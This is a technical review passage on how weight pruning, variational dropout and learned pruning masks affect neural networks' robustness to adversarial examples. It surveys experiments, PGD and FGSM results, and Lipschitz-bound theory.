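These studies suggest that heavy pruning contributes more to adversarial vulnerability than ranking by size does. When Merkle and colleagues deleted individual weights at random, ResNet18 had 86.20% clean accuracy at 93.75% sparsity, about the same as the 86.01% it had with global magnitude ranking, apparently because repeated retraining made up for the random choice. For individual weights, ranking mattered only at extreme sparsity. With one weight in 64 left, accuracy was 82.36% with global ranking and 48.79% with random deletion. When they pruned filters to 93.75% sparsity, random choice did better than global ranking, with 80.35% accuracy compared with 66.62%. They report that heavy pruning considerably lowered accuracy under PGD, and they don't identify any selection rule as an exception.

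Jordao and Pedrini tried five criteria for choosing filters in ResNet56. FGSM accuracy rose by between 3.00 and 4.29 points, with the ℓ1 norm in the middle at 3.75. They also gave the pruned architecture new random weights and trained it for as many epochs as the original network. It gained 3.64 points, almost as much as the fine-tuned version, so the gain did not come from the particular weights that pruning had kept. Training for twice as long reduced the gain to 1.64 points.

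The choice of pruning rule mattered more in the robot experiments. Pedley and colleagues found that magnitude ranking gave the steadiest balance between clean and robust reward. Deleting weights at random occasionally raised robustness but often ruined ordinary performance, and a gradient-based measure of each weight's importance did well only on hopper, a one-legged robot. Unlike many of the robust pruning methods that Piras and colleagues surveyed, none of these rules uses adversarial examples to decide which weights to keep.

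## Variational dropout and other learned pruning masks

Variational dropout learns during training which weights to delete, whereas magnitude pruning ranks the trained weights by size. It adds random noise to every weight, learns how much noise each one can tolerate, and removes those that are mostly noise. The resulting networks can be far sparser than those from magnitude pruning, which might make them easier to fool. Few studies have tested them against adversarial attacks, and most of the evidence comes from related methods that also learn a pruning mask.

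### A noise level for every weight

Ordinary dropout sets each input to a layer to zero with probability p at every training step, which discourages the network from relying on any one input. Gaussian dropout instead multiplies each input by a random number with mean 1 and variance α = p/(1 − p). A dropout rate of 0.5 corresponds to α = 1, and a rate of 0.95 to α = 19. Noise on the inputs amounts to noise on the weights, so a weight no longer has a single value and each training step draws a new one:

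w = θ(1 + √α · ξ),

where ξ is a random number from the standard normal distribution. The weight has mean θ and variance αθ².

Variational dropout learns α instead of fixing it. The first version, from 2015, kept α at or below 1 because larger values made training difficult. Molchanov, Ashukha and Vetrov (2017), in *Variational Dropout Sparsifies Deep Neural Networks*, gave every weight its own α and let it grow without limit. As a weight's α grows, its equivalent dropout rate approaches 100%, and the weight can be removed from the network.

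Training picks θ and α for every weight to maximise

Σ over training examples of E[log P(y | x, w)] − Σ over weights of KL(q ‖ prior).

The first sum measures how well the network fits the data. It is the log of the probability that the network gives to the correct label, averaged over the noise. The second sum is a penalty based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far a weight's learned distribution q is from a prior distribution chosen before training. The prior here treats every order of magnitude as equally likely, so the density of |w| is proportional to 1/|w|. With this prior, the penalty depends on α but not on θ. It has no exact formula, so Molchanov and colleagues fitted one:

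KL ≈ k₁ − k₁ · S(k₂ + k₃ log α) + ½ log(1 + 1/α),

where S(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ), k₁ = 0.63576, k₂ = 1.87320 and k₃ = 1.48695. The error is below 0.009 for every α. The penalty is 2.23 at α = 0.04, 0.43 at α = 1 and 0.02 at α = 25, so training raises a weight's noise unless this would cost more in data fit.

A large α on a large mean would swamp the layer's output with noise, so the mean shrinks as α grows. In a linear regression with one input, the best mean for a given α is

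θ = θ₀/(1 + α),

where θ₀ is the ordinary least-squares answer. At α = 25 the mean is 1/26 of θ₀, and the noise variance αθ² is only about 4% of θ₀². Both approach zero as α grows further, so setting such a weight to exactly zero hardly changes the predictions. This is why variational dropout usually needs no fine-tuning after the deletion.

Learning large values of α required one more change. The slope of w with respect to θ is 1 + √α · ξ, and training multiplies its correction to θ by this factor. At α = 25 the factor has a standard deviation of 5 around a mean of 1, so it has the wrong sign about 42% of the time. Molchanov and colleagues rewrote the same weight as

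w = θ + σξ, with σ² = αθ²,

and learned θ and σ instead of θ and α. The distribution of the weight stays the same, but its slope with respect to θ is now exactly 1.

### Small but precise, large but noisy

Molchanov and colleagues delete a weight when log α exceeds 3, which corresponds to a dropout rate above 95%. Since α is the square of σ/θ, this removes a weight if the standard deviation of its noise is more than about 4.5 times its mean. The rule can disagree with magnitude pruning, as it does for these two invented weights:

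| Weight | Mean θ | Standard deviation σ | α | log α | Variational dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.04 | −3.2 | keeps it |
| B | 0.30 | 1.5 | 25 | 3.2 | deletes it |

Magnitude pruning would delete A before B. Variational dropout keeps A because its value is small but precise, and deletes B because it is negative in 42% of draws despite its positive mean.

For weights with little noise, a short calculation shows what α measures. Near a trained weight, noise of variance σ² raises the total training loss by about ½Hσ², where H is the second derivative of the loss with respect to that weight. At small α, the KL penalty is close to a constant minus ½ log α. The sum of the two is smallest at σ² = 1/H, which gives

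α = 1/(Hθ²).

Variational dropout puts these weights in roughly the same order as the older method Optimal Brain Damage, which ranks weights by ½Hθ². A small weight is therefore kept if the loss is sensitive enough to it. Neither method accounts for altered images, since H describes the loss on unmodified ones.

### How far the networks shrink

Molchanov and colleagues compared variational dropout with the magnitude pruning of Han and colleagues on two small digit classifiers:

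| Network | Method | Error on MNIST | Reduction in nonzero weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-300-100 | none (dense) | 1.64% | 1× |
| LeNet-300-100 | magnitude pruning | 1.59% | 12× |
| LeNet-300-100 | variational dropout | 1.92% | 68× |
| LeNet-5 | none (dense) | 0.80% | 1× |
| LeNet-5 | magnitude pruning | 0.77% | 12× |
| LeNet-5 | variational dropout | 0.75% | 280× |

A 280-fold reduction leaves LeNet-5 with about 1,500 of its 430,000 weights, or 99.6% sparsity. On CIFAR-10, a larger network modelled on VGG kept its 7.3% error with 48 times fewer weights. In wider and narrower versions of that network, the reduction reached 68-fold with negligible accuracy loss. On CIFAR-100, it reached 41-fold with moderate loss.

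When training starts from random weights, variational dropout prunes many of them before they have learned anything useful, which raises sparsity but lowers accuracy. Molchanov and colleagues avoided this by starting from a trained dense network, which then needed only 10 to 30 more epochs. Another solution is to phase in the KL penalty gradually. With variational dropout, each pass through a layer takes about twice as long as usual.

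Molchanov and colleagues also trained networks on images with random labels. Networks with ordinary dropout memorised the labels, but variational dropout deleted every weight and left a network that gave the same answer for every image. They suggest that the method penalises memorisation, though they say this needs more investigation.

### Attacks on variational-dropout networks

Published attacks on these networks are scarce. Louizos and Welling (2017), in *Multiplicative Normalizing Flows for Variational Bayesian Neural Networks*, included one attack in a comparison of Bayesian networks, which learn a distribution for each weight instead of a single value. They trained LeNet classifiers on MNIST and on five classes of CIFAR-10. The layers of the variational-dropout network were 62% to 99.5% sparse on MNIST and 92.7% to 99.9% sparse on CIFAR-10. Its error on clean images was 0.9% on MNIST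 and 23% on CIFAR-10, compared with 0.6% and 24% for an ordinary network.

Louizos and Welling attacked the networks with FGSM at a range of perturbation budgets. They included a useful control, a Bayesian network with the same kind of noise but a prior that doesn't produce sparsity. On MNIST, ordinary dropout kept the highest accuracy overall, while the accuracy of their new method fell almost immediately to near chance. On CIFAR-10, all the networks were overconfident on adversarial examples. However, FGSM is a weak attack, the discussion of the results doesn't single out the sparse network, and the experiment doesn't establish whether sparsity helped or hurt.

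The claim that variational dropout makes networks easier to fool is therefore largely untested. Its extreme compression suggests that it probably does, but this is an inference from other methods. Merkle and colleagues found that heavy magnitude pruning greatly reduced robustness while clean accuracy held up, and variational dropout often removes even more weights. *HYDRA* (2020) found that robustness also fell faster than clean accuracy in adversarially trained networks as sparsity rose, though it fell more slowly in larger networks. Variational dropout's training objective may also remove the extra capacity that robustness needs, because the KL penalty applies to every precise weight and only better predictions on unmodified images can offset it.

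The inference could still be wrong. Variational dropout prunes layers unevenly. In LeNet-5, it removed 99.8% of the weights in the largest layer but only 67% in the first, which processes the image directly. Training with noise might also move the decision boundary away from the training images. A direct and fairly simple test would be to run AutoAttack on variational-dropout and magnitude-pruned networks of equal sparsity, and on the dense network that both came from.

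### Fixed weights and random weights

The result of such a test could depend on how the network runs after training. A phone would normally store only the means of the surviving weights and use them for every image, so an attacker who had those weights could run ordinary PGD. The network could instead keep the noise, drawing new weights several times for each image and averaging the predictions, as Louizos and Welling did with 100 draws. Random weights can mask gradients, because the attack computes its direction with one set of weights and the network classifies the image with another.

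An attacker can get around this by looking for a change that raises the average loss over many draws of the weights. *ADV-BNN* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2018) did this by drawing new weights at every PGD step, which largely cancelled out the noise in the gradients. Under this attack, Bayesian weights alone did not make image classifiers more robust. Adversarial examples from an ordinary network also transferred to the Bayesian one, causing about 85% of the accuracy loss that the Bayesian network's own adversarial examples caused.

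Liu and colleagues found that Bayesian weights helped when combined with adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.035, accuracy was 45.4%, compared with 31.1% for adversarial training alone. Their networks were dense, so the results are only indirect evidence about pruning, but they make it less likely that the noise in variational dropout protects a network by itself.

Less demanding tests can suggest the opposite. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks Against Different Types of Attacks*, Pang, Cheng and colleagues (2021) used PGD to reduce an ordinary network's accuracy on traffic signs to 2.4%, while fully Bayesian networks kept about 78%. But they built the adversarial examples on the ordinary network, so the Bayesian networks faced only a transfer attack. The comparison didn't include a second ordinary network with different starting weights, which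 might also have resisted many of the same examples.

Pruning may leave too little randomness to mask gradients. When Louizos and Welling trained networks only on digits and tested them on letters, the variational-dropout network was overconfident. They suspected that pruning had removed almost all the variation between draws.

### Distortion inside the network

Researchers have run stronger attacks on a close relative of variational dropout. Beta-Bernoulli dropout learns whether to keep each neuron or filter, so it is a form of structured pruning. Each unit k has a keep probability πₖ, and the prior pushes most of these probabilities towards zero. During training, the mask value for the unit is

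mₖ = S([log(πₖ/(1 − πₖ)) + log(u/(1 − u))] / τ),

where S is the same S-shaped function as before and u is a random number between 0 and 1. The mask value is above one half with probability πₖ, and a small τ brings it close to 0 or 1. Because it changes smoothly with πₖ, ordinary gradient training can adjust the keep probabilities. The method finally deletes the units that the mask would almost never keep.

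Madaan, Shin and Hwang (2020), in *Adversarial Neural Pruning with Latent Vulnerability Suppression*, used this method to test an idea about why attacks succeed. They conjectured that the main cause is distortion of the hidden features, the values that a network computes between its input and output. If hₗₖ is the value of feature k in layer l on a clean image, and h̃ₗₖ is its value on the adversarial version, the feature's distortion is

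vₗₖ = E|hₗₖ − h̃ₗₖ|,

averaged over images. The distortion V of the whole network is the average within each hidden layer, averaged again over those layers.

They attacked each network with 40-step PGD and random restarts. The ℓ∞ budget was 0.3 on MNIST and 0.03, or about 8/255, on the other two datasets. The figures are averages of five runs.

| Data | Network | Units removed | Clean | PGD | Distortion |
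|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | dense, ordinary training | 0% | 99.29% | 0.00% | 0.129 |
| MNIST | Bayesian-pruned, ordinary training | 83.5% | 99.34% | 0.00% | 0.091 |
| MNIST | dense, adversarial training | 0% | 99.14% | 88.03% | 0.045 |
| CIFAR-10 | dense, ordinary training | 0% | 92.76% | 13.79% | 0.077 |
| CIFAR-10 | Bayesian-pruned, ordinary training | 75.9% | 92.91% | 14.30% | 0.037 |
| CIFAR-10 | dense, adversarial training | 0% | 87.50% | 49.85% | 0.050 |
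| CIFAR-100 | dense, ordinary training | 0% | 67.44% | 2.81% | 0.143 |
| CIFAR-100 | Bayesian-pruned, ordinary training | 63.5% | 69.40% | 3.12% | 0.067 |
| CIFAR-100 | dense, adversarial training | 0% | 57.79% | 19.07% | 0.079 |

On CIFAR-10, Bayesian pruning halved the distortion but raised accuracy under PGD by only half a point, within the variation between runs. The difference was also small at a budget of 0.01, where neither network's accuracy was near zero (41.67% for the pruned network and 40.54% for the dense one). Another Bayesian method of learning the mask gave 12.28% accuracy at the larger budget, slightly below the dense network's. Removing about three quarters of the units therefore neither clearly helped nor harmed robustness. These results may be the best available guide to variational dropout, although the compression was much less extreme than variational dropout's.

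Accuracy under PGD after ordinary training on CIFAR-10 is surprisingly high. Wang and colleagues' dense network kept almost no accuracy under PGD, while this network kept 13.79%, and 13.68% when the attack ran for 1,000 steps. Gradient masking could explain why the extra steps made so little difference, and a gradient-free attack would help to check this.

The results also count against using distortion as a measure of robustness. The Bayesian-pruned CIFAR-10 network had less distortion than the adversarially trained one but was much easier to fool. Madaan and colleagues also tested an adversarially trained network with Bayesian weights. Its distortion was 0.267, more than three times that of the ordinary dense network, but it had 51.87% accuracy under PGD.

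Pruning lowers average distortion almost automatically, because a deleted unit always outputs zero. If pruning had removed 75.9% of the units in every layer and left the rest as distorted as before, the average would have fallen from 0.077 to about 0.019. It fell only to 0.037, so the surviving units may have been about twice as distorted as those in the dense network.

Distortion also depends on the scale of the features. These networks use ReLU units, which replace negative values with zero, so halving all the weights and biases in one layer and doubling the weights in the next would leave every prediction unchanged. But it would halve the measured distortion in the first layer.

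### Learning the mask under attack

Madaan and colleagues then used adversarial examples to decide which units to keep. Their method, ANP-VS (adversarial neural pruning with vulnerability suppression), starts from a network with ordinary training and repeats these steps for each batch of images:

1. Run PGD against the network with its current mask to produce adversarial images.
2. Update the weights to reduce J + λV, where J is the loss on clean and adversarial images, V is the distortion and λ sets how much distortion counts.
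3. Update the mask to reduce the loss on the adversarial images plus β times a KL penalty. A larger β removes more units.

A unit thus survives if it helps to classify images under attack. Madaan and colleagues also tested the mask and the distortion penalty separately:

| Training method | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, PGD | CIFAR-100, PGD | MNIST, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, dense | 87.50% | 49.85% | 19.07% | 88.03% |
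| With distortion penalty, dense | 87.44% | 51.52% | 20.06% | 90.36% |
| With learned mask | 88.36% | 55.63% | 22.20% | 90.12% |
| With both (ANP-VS) | 88.18% | 56.21% | 22.35% | 91.31% |

On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the learned mask accounts for most of the gain. The full method, ANP-VS, removed 76.5% of the units on CIFAR-10 and cut computation by a factor of 2.4, yet its accuracy under PGD was 6.4 points higher than the dense network's. Part of this advantage may come from starting with a trained network. When Madaan and colleagues pretrained a dense network in a similar way before adversarial training, its accuracy under PGD was 52.25%, which reduces the advantage to about four points.

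Another of their experiments helps separate the effect of sparsity from that of the mask. They learned a mask by ordinary Bayesian pruning, froze it, and then trained the remaining network adversarially. This network was slightly more robust than the dense one but less accurate on clean images, and ANP-VS did much better. Sparsity alone therefore brought little benefit here, and most of the gain came from learning the mask on adversarial examples. Beyond about 80% sparsity, both clean and robust accuracy fell for ANP-VS too. The attacks were PGD and transferred examples, so the advantage might have been smaller under AutoAttack.

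### A mask trained on several styles of image

*Domain-Aware Pruning*, from August 2026, reports much larger gains without adversarial training. The method freezes the weights of a trained ResNet-50, a 50-layer image classifier, and trains only a score for each weight, which sets the probability of keeping that weight. For 100,000 steps, it applies random masks drawn from these probabilities and adjusts the scores to reduce the loss and reach the desired sparsity.

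The method also checks whether different styles of image, such as photographs and cartoons, would move each weight in the same direction. Suppose two of three styles would increase a weight and the third would decrease it. One pair of styles agrees and two pairs disagree, so the average agreement is −1/3, and the method becomes less likely to keep the weight. If all three agree, it becomes more likely to keep it. At test time, the network keeps every weight with a keep probability above 50%. The mask is then fixed, so random sampling can't cause gradient masking.

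The table shows accuracy under PGD on two image collections, PACS and OfficeHome, for styles that the networks saw in training:

| ℓ∞ budget | PACS, dense | PACS, 80% sparsity | OfficeHome, dense | OfficeHome, 80% sparsity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none (clean) | 95.98% | 96.19% | 82.03% | 78.33% |
| 0.5/255 | 81.04% | 91.37% | 56.20% | 66.26% |
| 1/255 | 64.98% | 84.98% | 39.20% | 54.62% |
| 2/255 | 35.52% | 69.32% | 19.11% | 34.49% |
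| 4/255 | 15.67% | 40.67% | 8.02% | 15.22% |
| 8/255 | 5.66% | 12.41% | 2.54% | 4.13% |

The gap on PACS was 34 points at 2/255 and narrowed at larger budgets as both networks' accuracy approached zero. On PACS images in an unfamiliar style, the sparse network had no advantage at 8/255, with 4.06% accuracy compared with 4.44% for the dense one.

Sparsity alone probably doesn't explain gains this large, since magnitude pruning to similar sparsity brought no such gain for Merkle and colleagues' ResNet18. The 100,000 steps of mask training are a form of further training, even though the surviving weights never change. The comparison between styles could also matter. The paper suggests that the weights that respond to style may be the ones attacks exploit, but acknowledges that sensitivity to style is not the same as sensitivity to adversarial changes.

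The paper already contains one of the networks needed to separate these explanations. It trained masks without the comparison between styles and measured their accuracy on unfamiliar images, but reported no attacks on them. Attacking a magnitude-pruned network would also help, but that network would need fine-tuning first, because magnitude pruning to 80% sparsity without fine-tuning cut average accuracy on unfamiliar PACS styles from 84.38% to 46.92%.

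The attacks were also fairly light, with PGD taking five steps at budgets up to 1/255 and ten at larger ones, each half the size of the budget. Two common signs of gradient masking are absent, since PGD was more effective than FGSM and attacks always succeeded more often at larger budgets. At 8/255 on PACS, for example, the sparse network kept 71.45% accuracy under FGSM but only 12.41% under PGD. But mask training may have changed the scale of the network's class scores, which can weaken PGD, so AutoAttack would be a better test of how much of the gap is real.

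## Why moderate sparsity can help and extreme sparsity hurts

How easily an attacker can fool a classifier depends on the correct class's lead in score over the other classes and on how sensitive that lead is to changes in the input. Pruning usually reduces both. The network becomes harder to fool if the sensitivity falls more than the lead, and easier to fool if the lead falls more. This could explain why Merkle and colleagues found little harm at 50% and 75% sparsity but a large loss at 93.75%.

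### A linear classifier

A linear classifier with two classes decides by the sign of its score, w·x. An ℓ∞ attacker with budget ε can shift this score by ε times the ℓ1 norm of w, and an ℓ2 attacker by ε times the ℓ2 norm. The distance from x to the decision boundary is therefore

|w·x| / ‖w‖₁ for ℓ∞ attacks, and |w·x| / ‖w‖₂ for ℓ2 attacks.

Suppose w = (1, 1, 0.2) and x = (1, 1, 0.1), and magnitude pruning deletes the third weight:

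| | w·x | ‖w‖₁ | ‖w‖₂ | ℓ∞ distance | ℓ2 distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three weights | 2.02 | 2.2 | 1.428 | 0.918 | 1.414 |
| Third weight deleted | 2 | 2 | 1.414 | 1 | 1.414 |

The third weight supplied 1% of the score but 9% of the ℓ1 norm, so it helped an ℓ∞ attacker more than it helped the classifier. Deleting it lowered both the score and the ℓ2 norm by about 1%, so the ℓ2 distance to the decision boundary hardly changed.

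If the score and the weight are both positive, deleting the weight raises the ℓ∞ distance exactly when its input is smaller than the current distance. Here the third input is 0.1 and the current distance is 0.918, so deleting the third weight raises the distance. If that input had been 2, deleting its weight would have lowered the distance from 1.09 to 1. As pruning continues, eventually no remaining weight is worth deleting. In this example, removing the second weight as well would leave the ℓ∞ distance at 1 and cut the ℓ2 distance from 1.414 to 1.

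Guo and colleagues proved a version of this for whole datasets. Let t be the classifier's accuracy, the same for two equally common classes, and let μ₊ and μ₋ be the average correctly classified image in each class. Then

average ℓ2 distance = (t/2) · w·(μ₊ − μ₋) / ‖w‖₂,

accuracy under FGSM ≤ (t/2) · w·(μ₊ − μ₋) / (ε‖w‖₁),

where misclassified images count as distance zero. The ℓ2 distance is largest when w points along μ₊ − μ₋, which is usually a dense direction, so there is no reason to expect sparsity to help. A sparse w can raise the limit on FGSM accuracy, but this is only an upper limit and the actual accuracy need not rise with it.

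One study tested ten linear classifiers that told MNIST 1s from 7s with 99.17% accuracy. In each of up to sixteen rounds, it deleted the smallest third of the remaining weights and retrained the classifiers. Accuracy under FGSM at ε = 0.1 tended to rise with sparsity, but the average DeepFool distance fell slightly after the first round, from 2.0103 to 2.0009. With all ten digits, the ℓ2 distance also started to fall much earlier than clean accuracy.

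### The theory for deep networks

The same ratio gives a guarantee for deep networks. Let g_c(x) be the score of the predicted class and g_k(x) the score of a rival. The Lipschitz constant L_k limits how fast the lead g_c − g_k can change per unit of change in the input, anywhere within some radius of x. Inside that radius, no change smaller than

min over k of (g_c(x) − g_k(x)) / L_k

can alter the label. For a linear classifier this is the exact distance to the boundary. For a deep network it is a cautious estimate, and the boundary may be much farther away. To take some invented numbers, a lead of 3 and a Lipschitz constant of 10 guarantee a distance of 0.3. If pruning lowers them to 2.4 and 6, the guarantee rises to 0.4. If more pruning lowers them to 1 and 4, it falls to 0.25.

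Guo and colleagues' main theorem concerns networks of ReLU units. It treats pruning as a lottery in which each weight in layer j disappears independently with probability αⱼ. Averaged over all such masks, the Lipschitz constant satisfies

E[L_k] ≤ C · (1 − η(α₁, …, α_{d−1}; x)),

where C depends on the sizes of the unpruned weight matrices and η grows as any of the d − 1 hidden layers gets sparser. The upper bound therefore falls as sparsity rises. Guo and colleagues conclude that an appropriately sparse network should be harder to fool.

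The theorem can't explain robustness gains at moderate sparsity, because η comes from the chance that every neuron in the last hidden layer is switched off. When that happens, the scores stop responding to the input and the Lipschitz constant is zero. In LeNet-300-100, the last hidden layer has 100 neurons with 300 inputs each. Suppose random pruning removes 90% of the weights and half of the earlier neurons are already off. By the proof's formula, each neuron then has a chance of about 0.95³⁰⁰, or 2 in 10 million, of being off. The chance that all 100 are off is less than 10⁻⁶⁰⁰, so the bound hardly changes until the network is nearly useless.

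A better argument is that pruning reduces the Frobenius norm of the weight matrices. This norm, the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries, limits how much a layer can stretch an input. Deleting a random 90% of the weights cuts the norm to about 32% of its original value, but networks are rarely pruned at random. If the weights follow a bell curve centered at zero, deleting the 90% that are smallest in magnitude leaves the norm at about 66%, because the large weights remain. Fine-tuning can then enlarge them.

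### A smaller bound and a larger stretch

The Frobenius norm is only an upper limit on how much a layer can stretch an input, measured in ℓ2. The exact maximum is the layer's spectral norm, which can increase when a weight is deleted. For example, a layer with two inputs and two outputs whose weight matrix has rows (1, 1) and (1, −0.99) has a spectral norm of about 1.42. Magnitude pruning would delete the −0.99 first because it is the smallest entry by absolute value. The rows would then be (1, 1) and (1, 0), and the spectral norm would rise to about 1.62.

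The negative weight had been useful because it made the inputs partly cancel in the second output. Before pruning, the input (0.85, 0.53), which has length 1, produced outputs of 1.38 and 0.33. After pruning, it produces 1.38 and 0.85, so an attacker can now move both outputs strongly with one change to the input.

The limit that Pedley and colleagues proved for attacks on robot controllers has the same weakness. For each layer, it uses the smaller of the Frobenius norm and the square root of the product of the largest absolute column sum and the largest absolute row sum. In the example, this limit falls from 1.995 to 1.732 while the true stretch rises. Pedley and colleagues also derived a tighter limit that need not fall with pruning.

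They also derive an upper bound on a pruned controller's shortfall under attack. The bound is the sum of three terms: the original controller's shortfall without an attack, a penalty that grows with the size of the deleted weights, and a limit on how much the attack can take away. Pruning raises the second term and lowers the third, so some intermediate sparsity may be best. This fits their robot results, but because every term is an upper bound, the formula doesn't determine where the best sparsity lies or whether it is above zero.

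None of these bounds on the Lipschitz constant covers the other half of the ratio, the correct class's lead. The deleted weights helped to produce that lead, and at 100% sparsity both the lead and the Lipschitz constant are zero. Barsbey and colleagues use Lipschitz bounds to argue that structured compressibility can lower robustness, so a Lipschitz argument doesn't always favour compression.

Pruning can also make robustness easier to prove. *Can Pruning Improve Certified Robustness of Neural Networks?* (2022) studied certified robustness, the share of images for which a verifier can prove that no change within the budget alters the label. ReLU neurons that could be either on or off within the budget make such proofs difficult, because the verifier must approximate them or check both cases. Pruning generally raised certified robustness by tightening the verifier's estimates, so some of the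 gain may come from images that were already safe but that the verifier could not previously certify.

### Robustness rises, then falls

Guo and colleagues tested deep networks in the same way as linear ones. They trained ten dense copies each of two LeNet digit classifiers, a VGG-like network and a 32-layer ResNet for CIFAR-10, then pruned and retrained them in rounds. They attacked the networks with FGSM, a randomised version of it, DeepFool and the Carlini–Wagner attack. As sparsity rose, accuracy under the ℓ∞ attacks and the average ℓ2 distance needed to fool the network increased up to a threshold, then dropped sharply. The ℓ2 distance sometimes dropped before clean accuracy did.

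The DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner results matter most because these attacks measure distances, which avoids the floor effect. However, some ResNets resisted DeepFool's first step in a way that made its later steps of little use, and an attack that stalls can overstate the distance.

Guo and colleagues saw the same rise and fall when they made the neurons' outputs sparse instead of the weights. They added a penalty on the size of these outputs during training on MNIST, which left more neurons at zero for any given image:

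| Network | Inactive neurons before the last layer | Clean | FGSM | DeepFool distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-300-100 | 45.25% | 98.20% | 28.62% | 1.32 |
| LeNet-300-100 | 75.92% | 98.27% | 39.93% | 1.59 |
| LeNet-300-100 | 95.22% | 97.96% | 20.98% | 1.14 |
| LeNet-5 | 51.26% | 99.11% | 73.88% | 2.78 |
| LeNet-5 | 97.54% | 99.19% | 77.29% | 3.17 |
| LeNet-5 | 99.64% | 99.10% | 67.41% | 2.08 |

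Between the last two rows, LeNet-5 lost a third of its DeepFool distance and only 0.09 points of clean accuracy.

Guo and colleagues found a similar loss in a LeNet-5 that they downloaded in both dense and pruned form. The pruned version had 108 times fewer weights, or 99.07% sparsity. Its average DeepFool distance was 1.74, compared with 2.72 for the dense version, and its accuracy under FGSM was 67.9%, compared with 78.9%. Guo and colleagues warned against "over-pruning" and advised testing robustness as well as accuracy during pruning.

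The theorem doesn't predict this decline, which is the most important feature of the curves. NeurIPS accepted the paper, but one reviewer wrote that the sudden drop in robustness raised doubts about the proof, and asked why other work that year, including the study by Wang, Ding and colleagues, had reached the opposite conclusion (NeurIPS, 2018). The drop is compatible with the proof, since an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant can keep falling while the lead collapses.

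### Sparsity or lost capacity

Guo and colleagues blamed the decline on a loss of capacity, the range of functions a network can represent. Ordinary pruning can't test this explanation because it makes a network sparser and smaller at the same time. In *Understanding the effect of sparsity on neural networks robustness*, Timpl, Entezari and colleagues (2021) separated the two by widening the network and then deleting enough weights to restore the original number of nonzero weights.

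Timpl and colleagues used a method from *Are wider nets better given the same number of parameters?* (2020), in which a random mask removes weights from every layer before training and then stays fixed. Their smallest network had one hidden layer of 128 neurons, which on MNIST needs 101,632 weights, excluding biases. They kept the number of weights constant while doubling the width up to eight times, to 32,768 neurons, where the weights fill only 0.4% of the possible connections. They widened VGG11 and ResNet18 in the same way, starting from versions with 16 channels in the first layer instead of the usual 64. They trained all the networks on ordinary images from MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

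Accuracy under a variant of FGSM and three iterative attacks, including PGD, first rose as the networks became wider and sparser. It fell only at extreme sparsity, when clean accuracy fell too. Timpl and colleagues found the same pattern when they blurred or otherwise corrupted the images, and when they added random noise to the weights. They concluded that the rapid loss of robustness in earlier pruning studies came from reduced capacity rather than from sparsity.

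They attribute the eventual decline to loose connections between layers, which a rough calculation can illustrate. The 128-neuron network has 1,280 weights leading to its ten outputs. If every layer keeps the same share of its connections, the 32,768-neuron version also has 1,280 output weights, so at least 96% of its hidden neurons have no connection to any output. Only about 5,200 of the 101,632 weights lie on a path from an input to an output, so the network has lost about 95% of its usable capacity even though it has the same number of weights.

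Depth makes the problem worse. Timpl and colleagues also duplicated layers instead of widening them, and compared VGG and ResNet architectures of different depths. Accuracy and robustness to noise peaked at fairly small depths, and sparse VGG networks were hard to train at all. ResNets did better, probably because their skip connections carry signals past sparse layers. When the wide networks were instead trained densely and their smallest weights deleted afterwards, without fine-tuning, performance declined sooner.

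The experiment is good evidence that zeros are not harmful in themselves. It is weaker evidence about the effect of pruning an existing network, because it compares the sparse network with a small dense network that has the same number of weights, not with the wide dense network. The attack results are also hard to interpret because they appear only as curves, with no stated perturbation budget, and the networks had ordinary training. If clean accuracy rises with width, accuracy under a weak attack may rise simply because clean accuracy does.

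Capacity may not be the only reason width helps, either. *Are wider nets better given the same number of parameters?* found that, at a fixed weight count, clean accuracy improved with width up to a point, even in networks without ReLU units. Those networks can compute only linear functions at any width, so their improvement must come from something else, perhaps easier training.

### A rising floor

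There is a theoretical reason to expect smaller networks to be less smooth. *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry* (2021) considers a network with p weights that fits n noisy training examples, each made of d numbers, more closely than the noise should allow. Up to constants and logarithmic factors, its Lipschitz constant must be at least about

√(nd / p).

Deleting 90% of the weights raises this lower bound on the Lipschitz constant by a factor of √10, or about 3.2. A network needs about nd weights to fit the data smoothly. Guo and colleagues' upper bound falls with sparsity while this lower bound rises, but the two don't contradict each other, because a network that has become too small can fail to fit the training data, and then the lower bound no longer applies.

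The law can't be used to predict the sparsity at which a real network will fail. For MNIST, nd is about 47 million, yet the dense LeNet-5 classifies digits well with 430,000 weights. Handwritten digits are much simpler than arbitrary lists of 784 numbers. The law's constants are also unknown in practice. The law also suggests using weights for depth rather than width, the reverse of what worked for Timpl and colleagues, who had to keep sparse layers connected.

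The original proof requires the data to be concentrated about as tightly as a bell curve. *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates* (2026) proves the same floor for some data with heavier tails, if the network class meets an extra condition on its capacity. The paper doesn't test any pruned networks.

Earlier experiments also fit the capacity explanation. Mądry and colleagues found that very small networks could learn to classify digits but not to resist PGD attacks. In *HYDRA*, larger networks lost robustness more slowly as sparsity increased.

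### Putting the deleted weights back

Wang, Liao and colleagues (2020), in *Achieving Adversarial Robustness via Sparsity*, provide a more direct test with adversarially trained networks. They argue that a network can benefit from sparse weights and high capacity together. Their theorem is close to one of Guo and colleagues' intermediate results:

L_k ≤ ‖w_c − w_k‖_q · ‖W₁‖_p · … · ‖W_{d−1}‖_p, with 1/p + 1/q = 1,

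where W₁ to W_{d−1} are the hidden layers' weight matrices, and w_c and w_k are the last layer's weights for the predicted class and its rival. The bound covers ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks. Wang, Liao and colleagues take it to mean that weights closer to zero make a network more robust, so they count a network with many small weights as sparse even if few of them are exactly zero. They also apply the formula with p = 0, which would count nonzero weights, but the theorem doesn't cover that case.

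Small weights alone don't make a network more robust to adversarial attacks. Halving every weight in a ReLU network without biases shrinks its Lipschitz constant, but it also shrinks the correct class's lead over the other classes by the same factor. The network's predictions don't change, so each input stays the same distance from the decision boundary.

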